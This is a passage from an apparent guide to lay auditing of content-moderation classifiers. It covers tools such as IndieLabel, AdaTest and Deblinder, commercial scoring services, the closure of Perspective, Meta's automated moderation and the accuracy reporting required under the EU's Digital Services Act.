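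The user can guard against this by also reading some comments where the tool shows no disagreement. In the worst case above, 10 of the 90 unhighlighted comments are real errors, so reading 20 of the 90 at random gives a 93% chance of finding at least one error.

### What 17 people found with it

Lam and colleagues had 17 people without technical backgrounds audit Perspective with IndieLabel. Experts had already audited this classifier, so the team could compare the findings. Working independently, the participants found the kinds of problems that earlier audits had reported, as well as some that had received little attention. One was that Perspective under-flagged veiled hate that perpetuates stigma, which might include "It's so brave of the school to let someone like her teach" (an invented example). Participants also found that it over-flagged slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed,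 and comments about sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault.

Other research supports both main findings, so the participants weren't merely reporting quirks of IndieLabel's predictions. Perspective had failed most of HateCheck's reclaimed-slur cases, and the guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested missed much of the hate that contained no slurs or insults. But each participant chose which topics and comments to look at, so their findings can't show how often Perspective made these errors.

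Some participants thought a slur for people with intellectual disabilities was a problem only when used to insult someone, while others didn't want it used in their community at all. Averaging their ratings would have hidden the choice between these views. Lam told Stanford HAI that developers should know about such differences and decide openly which view their system will follow.

### The public version

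In *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, Lam, Pan and colleagues later announced a public version of IndieLabel on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and small applications. They built it with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit that keeps a database of reported flaws in AI systems (AVID). As a reason for involving the public, they mention Twitter's image-cropping tool. Users noticed in 2020 that it favoured white faces and women, although Twitter had tested it for race and gender bias and apparently found none.

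According to Hugging Face's *Commit History*, a log of changes to the software, the developers reworked the tool so users could rate comments and finish an audit in one sitting. They also added automatic usernames, an option to choose which reports to send to the database, and a note that the tool is a prototype.

AVID's *indie-label* shows the application running in 2025, after a developer fixed problems with other software it relies on. In May 2026, AVID listed it as "Sleeping" and last updated on April 25, 2025. Hugging Face uses this label for applications it has suspended after a period without visitors, and opening the page usually restarts them. The bigger problem is that Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, so an IndieLabel audit will soon describe a classifier that nobody can use. Developers could rebuild the tool around another classifier, but few companies publish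 all the data they would need: a large set of posts, the classifier's scores, and ratings from individual annotators.

### AdaTest

IndieLabel can search only the comments in its collection, so it can't find an error that none of them would trigger. AdaTest avoids this limit by having a language model write new sentences. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, but the method works with other language models.

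In AdaTest, the auditor creates a folder for a topic and enters a few sentences with the answers that the classifier should give. AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt, and a language model writes dozens of similar sentences. AdaTest runs these through the classifier and lists the likely failures first. The auditor reviews the top few, keeps the valid ones and moves related sentences into subfolders. The kept sentences go into the next prompt, which steers the suggestions towards realistic sentences that the classifier gets wrong.

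One tester used this process on a Microsoft classifier that labels texts positive, negative or neutral. It correctly gave "This is not good" a 0 confidence of being positive. That confidence rose to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" and, after further suggestions, to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". Without the suggestions, the tester might never have tried that last sentence, since the classifier had passed the obvious version.

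The auditor's judgement is essential because the language model can propose tests with the wrong expected answer. AdaTest proposed both "I am a racial minority" and "I'm tired of being silenced" as sentences that the classifier shouldn't label negative. The classifier labelled the first one negative, which is a real failure. The second one is actually negative, so the auditor has to reject it as a test.

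Ribeiro and Lundberg tested whether people with no background in programming or data science could use AdaTest. They recruited 24 such people in the United States, half progressive and half conservative, and asked them to find harmless political statements that Perspective would label toxic. For each side's opinions, participants spent 5 minutes writing sentences in a text box that showed the prediction as they typed, then 10 minutes using AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

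Everyone used AdaTest second, so practice explains some of the difference. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated that practice accounts for at most a factor of 2.5, which would still leave AdaTest with a fourfold advantage. In a smaller trial, one bilingual person without technical training spent 20 minutes looking for gender errors in a commercial translation system's Portuguese, and found 32 with AdaTest and 4 without it. These numbers measure how quickly people find failures, not how common the failures are.

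The participants also wrote on behalf of the political side they didn't belong to. Six other people checked whether they could imagine posting the statements attributed to their own side. They accepted statements from real members about twice as often as statements from imitators. Similarly, an auditor who doesn't speak AAE could easily collect hundreds of "failures" in sentences that no speaker would write. Using a language model trained on little everyday AAE would make this more likely.

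The same tests can also be used on more than one system. When Ribeiro and Lundberg took tests developed on Microsoft's classifier and ran them on Google's, most topics revealed failures immediately. The immigration topic didn't, but one round of new suggestions found some, such as "I am an immigrant myself", which Google's classifier labelled negative. A community could keep its test sentences and reuse them whenever a platform changes its classifier.

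### The original repair loop

AdaTest also has a second stage, in which developers train the classifier on the failed tests and then search for failures again, because a repair can cause other errors. After Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a classifier to stop labelling neutral statements about immigration as negative, it began to label strongly negative ones as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". The classifier had apparently learned that anything about immigration was neutral. They found the new error in another round of testing and fixed it by training the classifier on both kinds of sentence.

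"Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models" compares training on AdaTest's sentences with training on sentences made from templates, using one classifier for sentiment and another that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. A topic counted as broken if its error rate rose above 20%. AdaTest's sentences usually fixed the chosen topic and several others without breaking any, while the template sentences often broke some. On a difficult outside test of question pairs, the original classifier was right 44.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 53.8% after training with AdaTest and fell to 32.9% after training with templates. On ordinary question pairs, training with AdaTest lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

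The variety of the sentences was only part of the reason. Classifiers trained on only the first round of AdaTest's suggestions also tended to start failing on other topics, so the repeated testing must have mattered too. However, neither task involved toxicity or dialect. The developers also can't use the training sentences as evidence that the repair worked.

### AdaTest++

AdaTest is hard to steer because the auditor doesn't control what it counts as "similar" to their sentences. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, added a box where the auditor can request tests in ordinary words, such as "Write sentences about friendship". Because people often struggle to phrase such requests, the team watched six experts on algorithmic harm at work and turned their strategies into fill-in templates. One is for requesting sentences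 of a certain style about a certain subject, and another is for requesting variations on a fixed sentence with a gap.

AdaTest++ also displays a tree of all the topics covered so far, with the number of passed and failed tests in each. The auditor can mark a test "Pass", "Fail" or "Not sure", and tests marked "Not sure" go to a separate folder. This helps when the rule for labeling posts is unclear, which more testing can't fix. One participant, for example, couldn't decide whether a classifier should call "She is an illegal immigrant" negative.

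Six employees of a large technology company tried the tool for 30 minutes each. All of them had used language models before, and five had professional experience with machine learning, so we can learn little from them about lay auditors. Three tested Microsoft's sentiment classifier, and three tested a question-answering program based on GPT-3.

| Average per person | Sentiment classifier | Question-answering program |
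|---|---|---|
| Failed tests saved | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Passed tests saved | 24.0 | 21.3 |
| "Not sure" | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Share of failures written by the language model | 80% | 64% |

The participants found, for example, that the sentiment classifier labelled "He was born into a wealthy family" positive and "He was born into a poor family" negative. They found 0.83 failures per minute, within the range of 0.6 to 2 from earlier AdaTest studies, which used an easier task. Nobody did the same task with the original AdaTest, so the study can't show that the additions to it helped.

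The participants' habits are more informative than their totals. One asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons but didn't ask for unbiased sentences about Mormons, so either the bias described or the word "Mormon" could have caused a failure. Two others, convinced that the question-answering program couldn't do arithmetic, didn't save the questions it got right. AdaTest may encourage this habit by showing the likely failures first. An auditor can counteract it by requesting equal numbers of sentences that should pass and that should fail, and by saving every result.

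The question-answering program used the same language model that suggested the tests, and participants still found many errors, including a claim that there is no scientific proof that the Earth is round. A model can evidently write a question it can't answer correctly. But a person had to notice that the answer was wrong, and the model may never have suggested questions on subjects its training didn't cover.

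### Deblinder

Users of a platform come across errors without looking for them. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues built Deblinder to find patterns in users' descriptions of such errors (*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, 2021). They tested it on image software, mainly a program that decides whether a person in a photo is wearing glasses.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at photos that the program had misjudged and wrote a sentence about why it might have failed. The team collected 163 of these reports, and another 55 about a program that writes captions. Deblinder extracts key phrases from the reports and arranges them on a map, with phrases of similar meaning, such as "frames" and "rims", close together and common ones in larger type. A developer who clicks on a phrase sees the reports it came from and can group them under a named hypothesis, such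 as "misses glasses with thin rims".

Cabrera and colleagues warn that the reports can't confirm a hypothesis. People reported only failures, so the program might recognise most thin-rimmed glasses correctly. Their explanations could also be wrong. For example, the program might fail because people with thin rims happen to wear their glasses lower on the face. Deblinder has two ways to test a hypothesis. The developer can find new photos that fit it and count how many the program gets right, or edit a photo, for example by darkening the rims, and see whether the answer changes. Someone auditing a moderation classifier could do the same with new posts and contrast pairs.

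Ten people with at least three years of machine-learning experience used Deblinder, and seven of them independently suspected that the program made errors on glasses with thin, clear or missing rims. To test whether such hypotheses were useful, the team retrained the program with 673 extra photos of the suspected problems, such as clear glasses and covered faces. For comparison, they retrained it with 644 extra general photos of people with and without glasses. The targeted photos helped more at almost every training-set size, although the benefit shrank as the set grew.

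Writing the reports takes no technical skill, but in this study developers analysed them. The workers also saw only photos that the team already knew the program had misjudged. On a real platform, users would have to find the errors themselves. Wrongly flagged posts are easier to notice when the platform tells people it removed their post than when it shows the post to fewer people without telling them.

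### Language models as auditing assistants

Current language models can do more of this work, and several systems from 2025 and 2026 use them for parts of an audit. *Botender* (2025) uses one language model to write cases in which an online community's chatbot might behave badly and another to reject trivial or unrealistic cases. *Agent-Testing Agent* (2025) plans and holds test conversations with a chatbot in 20 to 30 minutes, while the ten human testers it was compared with took days. It found some of the same weaknesses as the testers and some that they had missed, but the testers were good at noticing problems of style. In *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026), a helper model sorts the words in another model's output into categories, and users can write rules that correct its sorting in later runs.

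These three systems examine text that an AI produces. So does *MonitrLLM* (2026), which lets a community collect its members' real conversations with language models and their accounts of what went wrong. WeAudit (Deng and others, 2025) helps users investigate AI-generated images together. *ORES-Inspect* (Levonian, Halfaker and Terveen, 2024) is a closer match for moderation. This web tool lets Wikipedia's editors audit the classifier that rates the quality of edits.

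A lay auditor can also use a general chatbot to look for patterns in a classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier wrongly flagged 60 of 1,000 harmless posts. The auditor gives the chatbot those 60 posts and asks what they have in common, and it replies that 24 contain "ain't". The auditor then needs to know how many of the other 940 posts contain the word, to judge whether the classifier wrongly flags posts with "ain't" more often than posts without it.

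| Harmless posts with "ain't" | False positive rate with "ain't" | False positive rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 | 24 of 400 (6.0%) | 36 of 600 (6.0%) |
| 80 of 1,000 | 24 of 80 (30.0%) | 36 of 920 (3.9%) |

In the first case the word makes no difference, and in the second the classifier wrongly flags posts containing it almost eight times as often. The auditor can do the counting in a spreadsheet instead of relying on the chatbot's arithmetic. Even in the second case, the auditor should repeat the test on new posts, because a chatbot searching 60 posts for any pattern will probably find one.

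Letting the chatbot decide which posts are harmless is riskier. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of research, reports that labels from language models have systematic biases in the same direction across data sets and prompts. Rewording the prompt or averaging several answers is therefore unlikely to cancel the bias. Switching to another company's model may not help much either, since nearly all the models in Törnberg's study were harsher on AAE. If the chatbot and the classifier both mislabel a reclaimed slur as an attack, the audit will count the false flag as correct.

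An auditor can check the helper before relying on it. Speakers of each variety label 50 posts, the helper labels the same posts without access to their labels, and the auditor compares the two sets. If the helper's labels differ from the speakers' on 3 of the 50 English posts and 20 of the 50 Twi posts, people should label all the Twi posts.

### Choosing between them

The table compares the tools as a lay auditor would encounter them.

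| Tool | Skill needed | Access needed | Unfamiliar varieties | Risk of shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndieLabel | Rating comments and writing notes | A large set of scored posts with individual annotators' ratings | Covers only what is in the posts and what the annotators understood | High if the same ratings trained the classifier |
| AdaTest and AdaTest++ | Judging sentences, plus a programmer to set it up | A way to submit many texts and see the results | Depends on the helper's knowledge, though speakers can add sentences | Moderate, because people label the tests but the helper chooses what to suggest |
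| Deblinder | None to report an error, but technical skill to analyse the reports | Users' reports and a way to test new cases | Covers whatever the reporters write, but the map may misplace dialect words | Low for the reports, higher for the grouping |
| General chatbot | Clear instructions and basic spreadsheet work | Posts and the classifier's verdicts | Varies, so speakers should check it | High if it labels posts, lower if it only suggests patterns |

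None of the tools solves the problem of auditing posts in a language variety that its software handles poorly. IndieLabel needs annotators who understood the variety, and AdaTest needs a language model that can write it. Many of the test cases that a language model wrote for SEAHateCheck failed to test the intended ability, even though they were in major national languages. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which describes work with educators in Hawai'i on designing audit tools, notes that researchers have paid less attention to tools for specific communities than to tools for individual users in general.

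For a variety with little text online, speakers can write the first 30 or 40 sentences themselves and use a language model only to suggest subjects they haven't covered. This is slower than accepting the model's sentences, but it keeps the wording their own. For AAE or another variety with plenty of text online, AdaTest's approach is probably the fastest way to find the kinds of errors a classifier makes, as long as speakers approve every sentence.

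## Testing the moderation systems that platforms run

Tools like AdaTest need a classifier that accepts text from outsiders, and a platform's own classifier usually doesn't, so what an auditor can learn depends on what the company makes available. Some companies run services that score any text a customer submits. An auditor can send these services test sentences and real posts and calculate both error rates. On a social-media platform, an outsider sees at most whether a post stayed up, not why. Companies also publish figures on their own accuracy. These can cover millions of posts, but the company chooses the sample and decides what counts as a mistake.

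### Five commercial scoring services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five services in 2024: Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. The study sent them about five million English queries. The texts came from four labelled collections with similar numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table gives results for two of these collections. Civil Comments contains long comments in which the hate is mostly explicit, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and indirect hate.

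| Service | Civil Comments: false positive rate | Civil Comments: miss rate | SBIC: false positive rate | SBIC: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

At these settings, a site using Google's service would wrongly flag more than half of the harmless comments in either collection. Perspective's AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw itself had published, but only 0.74 on SBIC. The first score is in line with the 0.97 to 0.99 that Jigsaw reported from its own tests. A company's accuracy figure can therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to how its classifier handles other kinds of post.

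Some of the misses come from where the threshold is set. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of indirect hate, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its AUC was 0.83, so it ranked the texts fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the hate. Perspective came with some advice on choosing a threshold, but the other four companies mostly left customers to choose their own. Google warned in its documentation, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy."

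The averages hid large differences between groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so the service must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. To test whether words for groups affected the scores, the researchers also made about 35,000 sentence pairs by replacing a word for a marginalised group with one for the corresponding majority. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts, enough to lift a harmless sentence from 0.3 to above a threshold of 0.5. Words for Latin Americans often lowered the score slightly, which fits the high miss rates for hate against them. OpenAI's service seemed the least affected by these substitutions.

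There is less evidence on dialect. Two of the researchers read and categorized 928 false positives, using Shapley values to see which words had raised the score. They attributed between 1% (Google) and 7% (Amazon and OpenAI) of each service's false positives to dialect. Neutral sentences that merely named a group accounted for 6% to 27%.

These figures are shares of errors, which depend on how much dialect the collections contain, so they don't show that dialect hardly matters. If 2% of the harmless texts were in AAE and accounted for 7% of the false flags, AAE would have a false positive rate almost four times that of the other texts. The researchers did not report how much AAE the collections contained. They also thought that 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives were hateful.

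A lay audit would be much smaller and cheap to run. At 2024 list prices, scoring 1,000 sentences of up to 100 characters cost about 10 cents with Amazon, 40 cents with Microsoft and 50 cents with Google, and the other two services were free. Someone would have to write a short program to submit the sentences. The results would apply only to the service as it was on the day of the test, and a platform that uses the service with a different threshold could have quite different error rates.

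### The closure of Perspective

Auditors will soon lose Perspective, the service that researchers have studied most. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw stopped considering requests from new users in February. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and the *New York Times* used it for its comment sections.

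The 2026 review of Perspective by Hartmann and colleagues covers 241 papers. In 83 of them, researchers tested Perspective or compared other classifiers with it. In another 140, they used it as a tool, for example to measure toxicity in online debates or to remove toxic text from a language model's training data. Errors in Perspective's scores could therefore affect findings and products unrelated to moderation.

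Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change or letting users choose an older version. In 2023, Pozzobon and others showed how much this could change results by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing whether language models produce toxic text. The texts were the same, but about 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had gone the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

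An auditor who scored AAE posts before an update to the moderation system and SAE posts after it could find a large gap that had nothing to do with dialect. The simplest precaution is to score both groups in one session, in mixed order, and record the date. Rescoring a few fixed sentences at the start of each session would also reveal many unannounced changes.

Outsiders could measure Perspective's biases but couldn't explain them. One study in the review found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the equivalent English insult scored 0.97. Others found that Perspective over-flagged African American English (AAE). The cause could have been the choice of annotators, their instructions from Jigsaw or the texts they saw, but Jigsaw did not publish enough information to separate these possibilities. Hiring different annotators wouldn't do much to correct the bias if the problem was the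 choice of texts. The documentation also left out basic facts, such as that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. An auditor testing long posts could have mistaken this limit for a failure to recognise the abuse at the end.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public collections to preserve some of the evidence. After the closure, an auditor can use these scores to compare error rates between groups in those collections, or to check an older study. The archive contains each text's score and record number but not the text itself, which the auditor has to get from the original collection, and some texts may no longer be available. The archive also can't score new sentences, so nobody will be able to test Perspective with new contrast pairs or a newly reclaimed word.

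None of the obvious replacements solves these problems. Users can keep their own copy of Detoxify, a free set of classifiers, so it can't change without their knowledge. But its developers trained it on Jigsaw's data, so it has probably learned many of the same biases. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but requests go to whichever model OpenAI currently labels the latest. Hartmann and colleagues recommend clearly versioned models that researchers can download and keep.

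They also warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw published training data, descriptions of the model and its own tests for bias, so outsiders had far more to criticise. A classifier from a company that publishes nothing may have the same faults or worse ones.

### What removals can show

To test whether a platform removes more harmless posts in one dialect than another, an auditor could post matched sentences and see which ones disappear. But many platforms forbid fake accounts, and a platform may treat an account differently because of its age, its history or complaints from other users. Posting hateful sentences to measure under-flagging would also expose real people to them.

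Such an audit may also need a very large sample. Suppose the platform wrongly removes 0.1% of harmless posts in SAE and 0.2% in AAE. By the sample-size formula given earlier, an auditor would need about 23,500 harmless posts in each dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Volunteers could follow that many real posts only with great effort, and they would have to record the posts before the platform removed them.

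Counting known removals is easier but shows less. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, a 2026 report from bdnews24, says that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier monthly rate. Meta may have become much more aggressive, but more people may also have reported takedowns to the group as it became better known. The counts don't show how many of the takedowns were wrong or how many similar accounts stayed up.

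A takedown that the company admits was wrong may have nothing to do with a text classifier. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a Meta executive first blamed an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting, and the next day said that security systems had detected an automated tool reading profiles and posts. Neither explanation concerns the wording of the coalition's posts, so it would be a mistake to count this case as an error by a biased text classifier.

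Data on users' appeals is also incomplete. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, of the Oxford Internet Institute, describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta acted against about twice as much nudity and sexual content as before. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that wrongful removals increased. The appeals don't show by how much, because many people never appeal. If two communities each lose 100 harmless posts, and 40 authors appeal in one but only 10 in the other, the second will seem to have far fewer wrongful removals. People who write in a language that the appeal form or the reviewers handle badly may be especially likely to give up.

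### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram

A company can also give an auditor access to its internal records. Meta did this for BSR, a consultancy it commissioned to examine how it had moderated posts during the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. In its assessment, published in September 2022, BSR concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content relative to the number of users, and had failed to remove harmful Hebrew content. Part of the reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

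BSR also judged that Meta's Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, which is less common than some other dialects. The classifier had been trained on human reviewers' decisions, and Meta had not consistently sent posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. Reviewers' misunderstandings could therefore become the classifier's errors, much as annotators' misreadings of AAE had in the research collections. BSR described the bias as unintentional, but said that Meta's practices had harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression.

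Meta afterwards introduced a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech and agreed to look into assigning Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect. The new classifier can reduce under-flagging in Hebrew without reducing over-flagging in Arabic, so the two changes need separate tests. BSR's public assessment did not give error rates by dialect, so outsiders have no baseline for judging Meta's later performance.

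### Meta's move to language models

Meta is now replacing much of the system that BSR examined. In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would introduce more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on human reviewers from outside companies. It said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to regional slang and code words. In an early test, they found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The announcement gives no accuracy figure for any language or dialect, and a system that handles a language may still handle it poorly, as the guard models' results in Arabic and romanised Hindi showed.

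Wallace, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that by June 2026 language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of requests for some kinds of violation by the end of the year.

In November, Meta employees told *The Guardian* that Meta's moderation systems handled nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and often removed posts they shouldn't have. They also said that users had a harder time getting mistakes corrected, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. These employees can see errors that outsiders can't, but they gave no error counts or comparisons between languages. Their reports are a good reason to audit moderation in languages other than English, but they can't establish how large the problem is.

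Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. If that is right, the systems may well be an improvement overall, but an average can conceal a decline in smaller languages. Suppose human reviewers make 10,000 decisions, 9,000 in major languages and 1,000 in smaller ones, and are wrong 10% of the time in both:

| | Major languages | Smaller languages | All mistakes |
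|---|---|---|---|
| **Human reviewers** | 900 of 9,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 |
| **AI system** | 650 of 9,000 (7.2%) | 220 of 1,000 (22%) | 870 |

The AI system makes 13% fewer mistakes in total, but more than twice as many in the smaller languages. Meta's statement fits both this result and an improvement in every language.

The same applies to a figure in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which says that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. A community that produces one in every 1,000 posts could have a tenth of them wrongly removed, and the overall figure would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. Because the figure is a share of all content, it also doesn't show what share of the removals were wrong.

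The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, may be able to find out more because it has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system. It plans to publish guidance for the whole industry, and in October 2026 it began a public consultation, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*. It asked for research on languages with little training data and recommendations for testing and auditing these systems. Lay auditors could usefully respond by repeating Sabadin and colleagues' recommendation to publish both error rates for every variety. The Board has already called for more transparent data, but the confidentiality of its access may limit what it can publish itself.

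### Accuracy figures under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies to publish reports on their moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated systems. Most small companies are exempt. Article 42, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, also requires very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to break these indicators down by each official language of the member states.

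The official reporting template covers the EU's 24 official languages, so a company doesn't have to report on Arabic or Hindi, even if millions of people in Europe use them. The template also has no categories for dialects, so a company would count AAE, Nigerian English and SAE together as English, and the average would hide any gap between them.

Companies first had to use the template in their reports on the second half of 2025, published in early 2026. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports of eight platforms. The table shows the overall results each platform reported and how it broke down its accuracy figures. The miss rate is the share of harmful content that a system fails to catch, or 100% minus recall.

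| Platform | Breakdown | Share of flags that are correct | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 96% | 48% |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 97% | 27% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 98% | 13% |
| X | 7 languages | 99.8% | 1.35% |
| Snapchat | By country | 94% | 5% |
| TikTok | By country | 98% | 6% |
| YouTube (user content) | By country | 86% | 99.85% |
| Pinterest | None | 96% | 7% |

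Only Facebook and Instagram met the requirement in full. The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn, which it elsewhere describes as reporting by country. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of its content, so it reported by country instead. Country figures can't show how well a system handles posts by Swedish speakers in Finland, for example, because those posts would be counted with everyone else's.

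The companies also probably didn't all measure the same thing. YouTube's figure, taken literally, would mean that its automated systems missed nearly every harmful item users posted, although they caught over 99.9% of harmful ads. The companies may have used different definitions or samples, so ranking them by miss rate would be unwise. The figures cover automated moderation overall, so good results for spam or nudity could hide poor results for hate speech.

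Several platforms also reported an accuracy close to 100%, but that figure is almost uninformative when few posts are harmful. If 1,000 posts in a million were harmful, a system with Facebook's figures would catch 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly flag about 22 harmless posts. Those roughly 502 errors would give it an accuracy of 99.95%, even though it missed nearly half of the harmful posts.

The share of flags that are correct is more informative, but by Chouldechova's equation, the false positive rate also depends on the share of posts that are harmful. In the example, the system wrongly flags about 22 of 999,000 harmless posts, or 0.002%. In a language where 10,000 posts in a million are harmful, a system with the same reported figures would wrongly flag about 217 of 990,000 harmless posts, or 0.022%. The platform would report identical results for the two languages even though harmless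 posts in the second were ten times as likely to be flagged.

The DSA's public database of moderation decisions can't fill this gap. The eight platforms added 630 million records for the second half of 2025, but the records don't include the posts themselves, so nobody can check a post's dialect or whether the decision was right. The database also doesn't always match the platforms' own reports. YouTube reported about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative under its own rules, while the database contained only about 170,000. X reported almost 21 million such actions, and the database contained none.

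### Requesting data from platforms

Researchers can ask for more than the published figures. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator, describes two routes under Article 40 of the DSA. Researchers who meet certain criteria can apply directly to a very large platform for data that is already public, such as a searchable collection of posts. Those who pass an official vetting process can request data that isn't public. Either way, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, meaning broad social harms that platforms may cause or worsen.

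Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues note that the law obliges Google to provide data, but not Jigsaw, which Google owns. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that significant legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder the research that Article 40 was meant to enable. The European Commission adopted the detailed rules for vetted access only in July 2025, and Davy expects it will take time to learn what the requests can achieve.

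A community group would probably need to work with a university, which could apply for the data and store it securely. For an audit of over-flagging, the most useful data would be a random sample of posts from before moderation, including those the platform later removed, with each post's score, the threshold in force and the action taken. A sample of only the posts that are still public would miss the ones wrongly removed. Members of the community could then sort the posts by dialect and judge which were harmless.

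## Checking lay reports and deciding whose judgement counts

Lay auditors who have found a problem still have to convince someone who can change the classifier. That person didn't see the test, may not speak the dialect and probably has many other complaints to read. A developer can't check a complaint as general as "Your filter is biased against Black users", even if it is true.

### What a usable report contains

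A developer can reproduce a result from details the auditor saved during the test, such as the exact texts and the system's version. The report must also give the expected answer and the reason for it, because someone who doesn't know the dialect may think the classifier was right. It should name the affected group and make a claim that new cases could disprove. Here is a short report about an invented comment filter whose rule forbids insults aimed at a person.

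| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | The filter flags harmless AAE sentences in which "his ass" means "him". |
| **System** | Comment filter 3.1, threshold 0.7, tested on November 12, 2026 |
| **Exact texts** | "I saw his ass yesterday" and "I saw him yesterday", plus 39 more pairs (attached, with scores) |
| **Expected answer** | Pass, for all 80 sentences |
| **Reason** | In AAE, "his ass" can simply mean "him", so these sentences insult nobody. |
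| **Result** | The filter flagged 31 of the 40 sentences with "his ass" and 1 of the 40 with "him". |
| **Group affected** | People who write AAE |
| **Judges** | The author and two other speakers, who read the sentences separately before seeing any scores |
| **How the claim can fail** | Other speakers write 20 new pairs. The claim fails if the filter flags fewer than 10 of the "his ass" sentences or more than 2 of the others. |
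| **Not tested** | How often people write such sentences in real posts |

The developer can see from the third-to-last entry whose reading the report relies on, and can use the next entry as a quick check. A filter that flagged only a fifth of such sentences would flag 10 or more out of 20 new ones about 0.3% of the time.

Auditors should write the reason themselves, even if a chatbot helps with the rest. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people test shopping chatbots with and without AI assistance. When an assistant drafted the reports, their median length rose from 16 words to 52, but people submitted 150 of 160 drafts unchanged. One participant admitted to not spending "much time actually thinking about it". The researchers recommend recording which parts an AI wrote and which version of the AI the auditor used. The four practitioners they interviewed,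 who evaluate AI systems, wanted enough detail to rerun a test after a fix.

### How other people checked the reports in WeAudit

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, studied lay reports with both the people who wrote them and the kind of people who would act on them. In a three-week study, 45 students at a US university spent 40 minutes looking for harmful output from Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions, and could then discuss their findings in an online forum. On the report form, students described what they had seen, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like without the problem. They could also tick a box to say that the report concerned their own identity.

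Of the students' 164 reports, 74% compared the results of different descriptions. One student saw nothing wrong with the images of "Pakistani people" until the tool showed them next to images of "Indian people", which were much better quality. Contrast pairs rely on the same kind of comparison.

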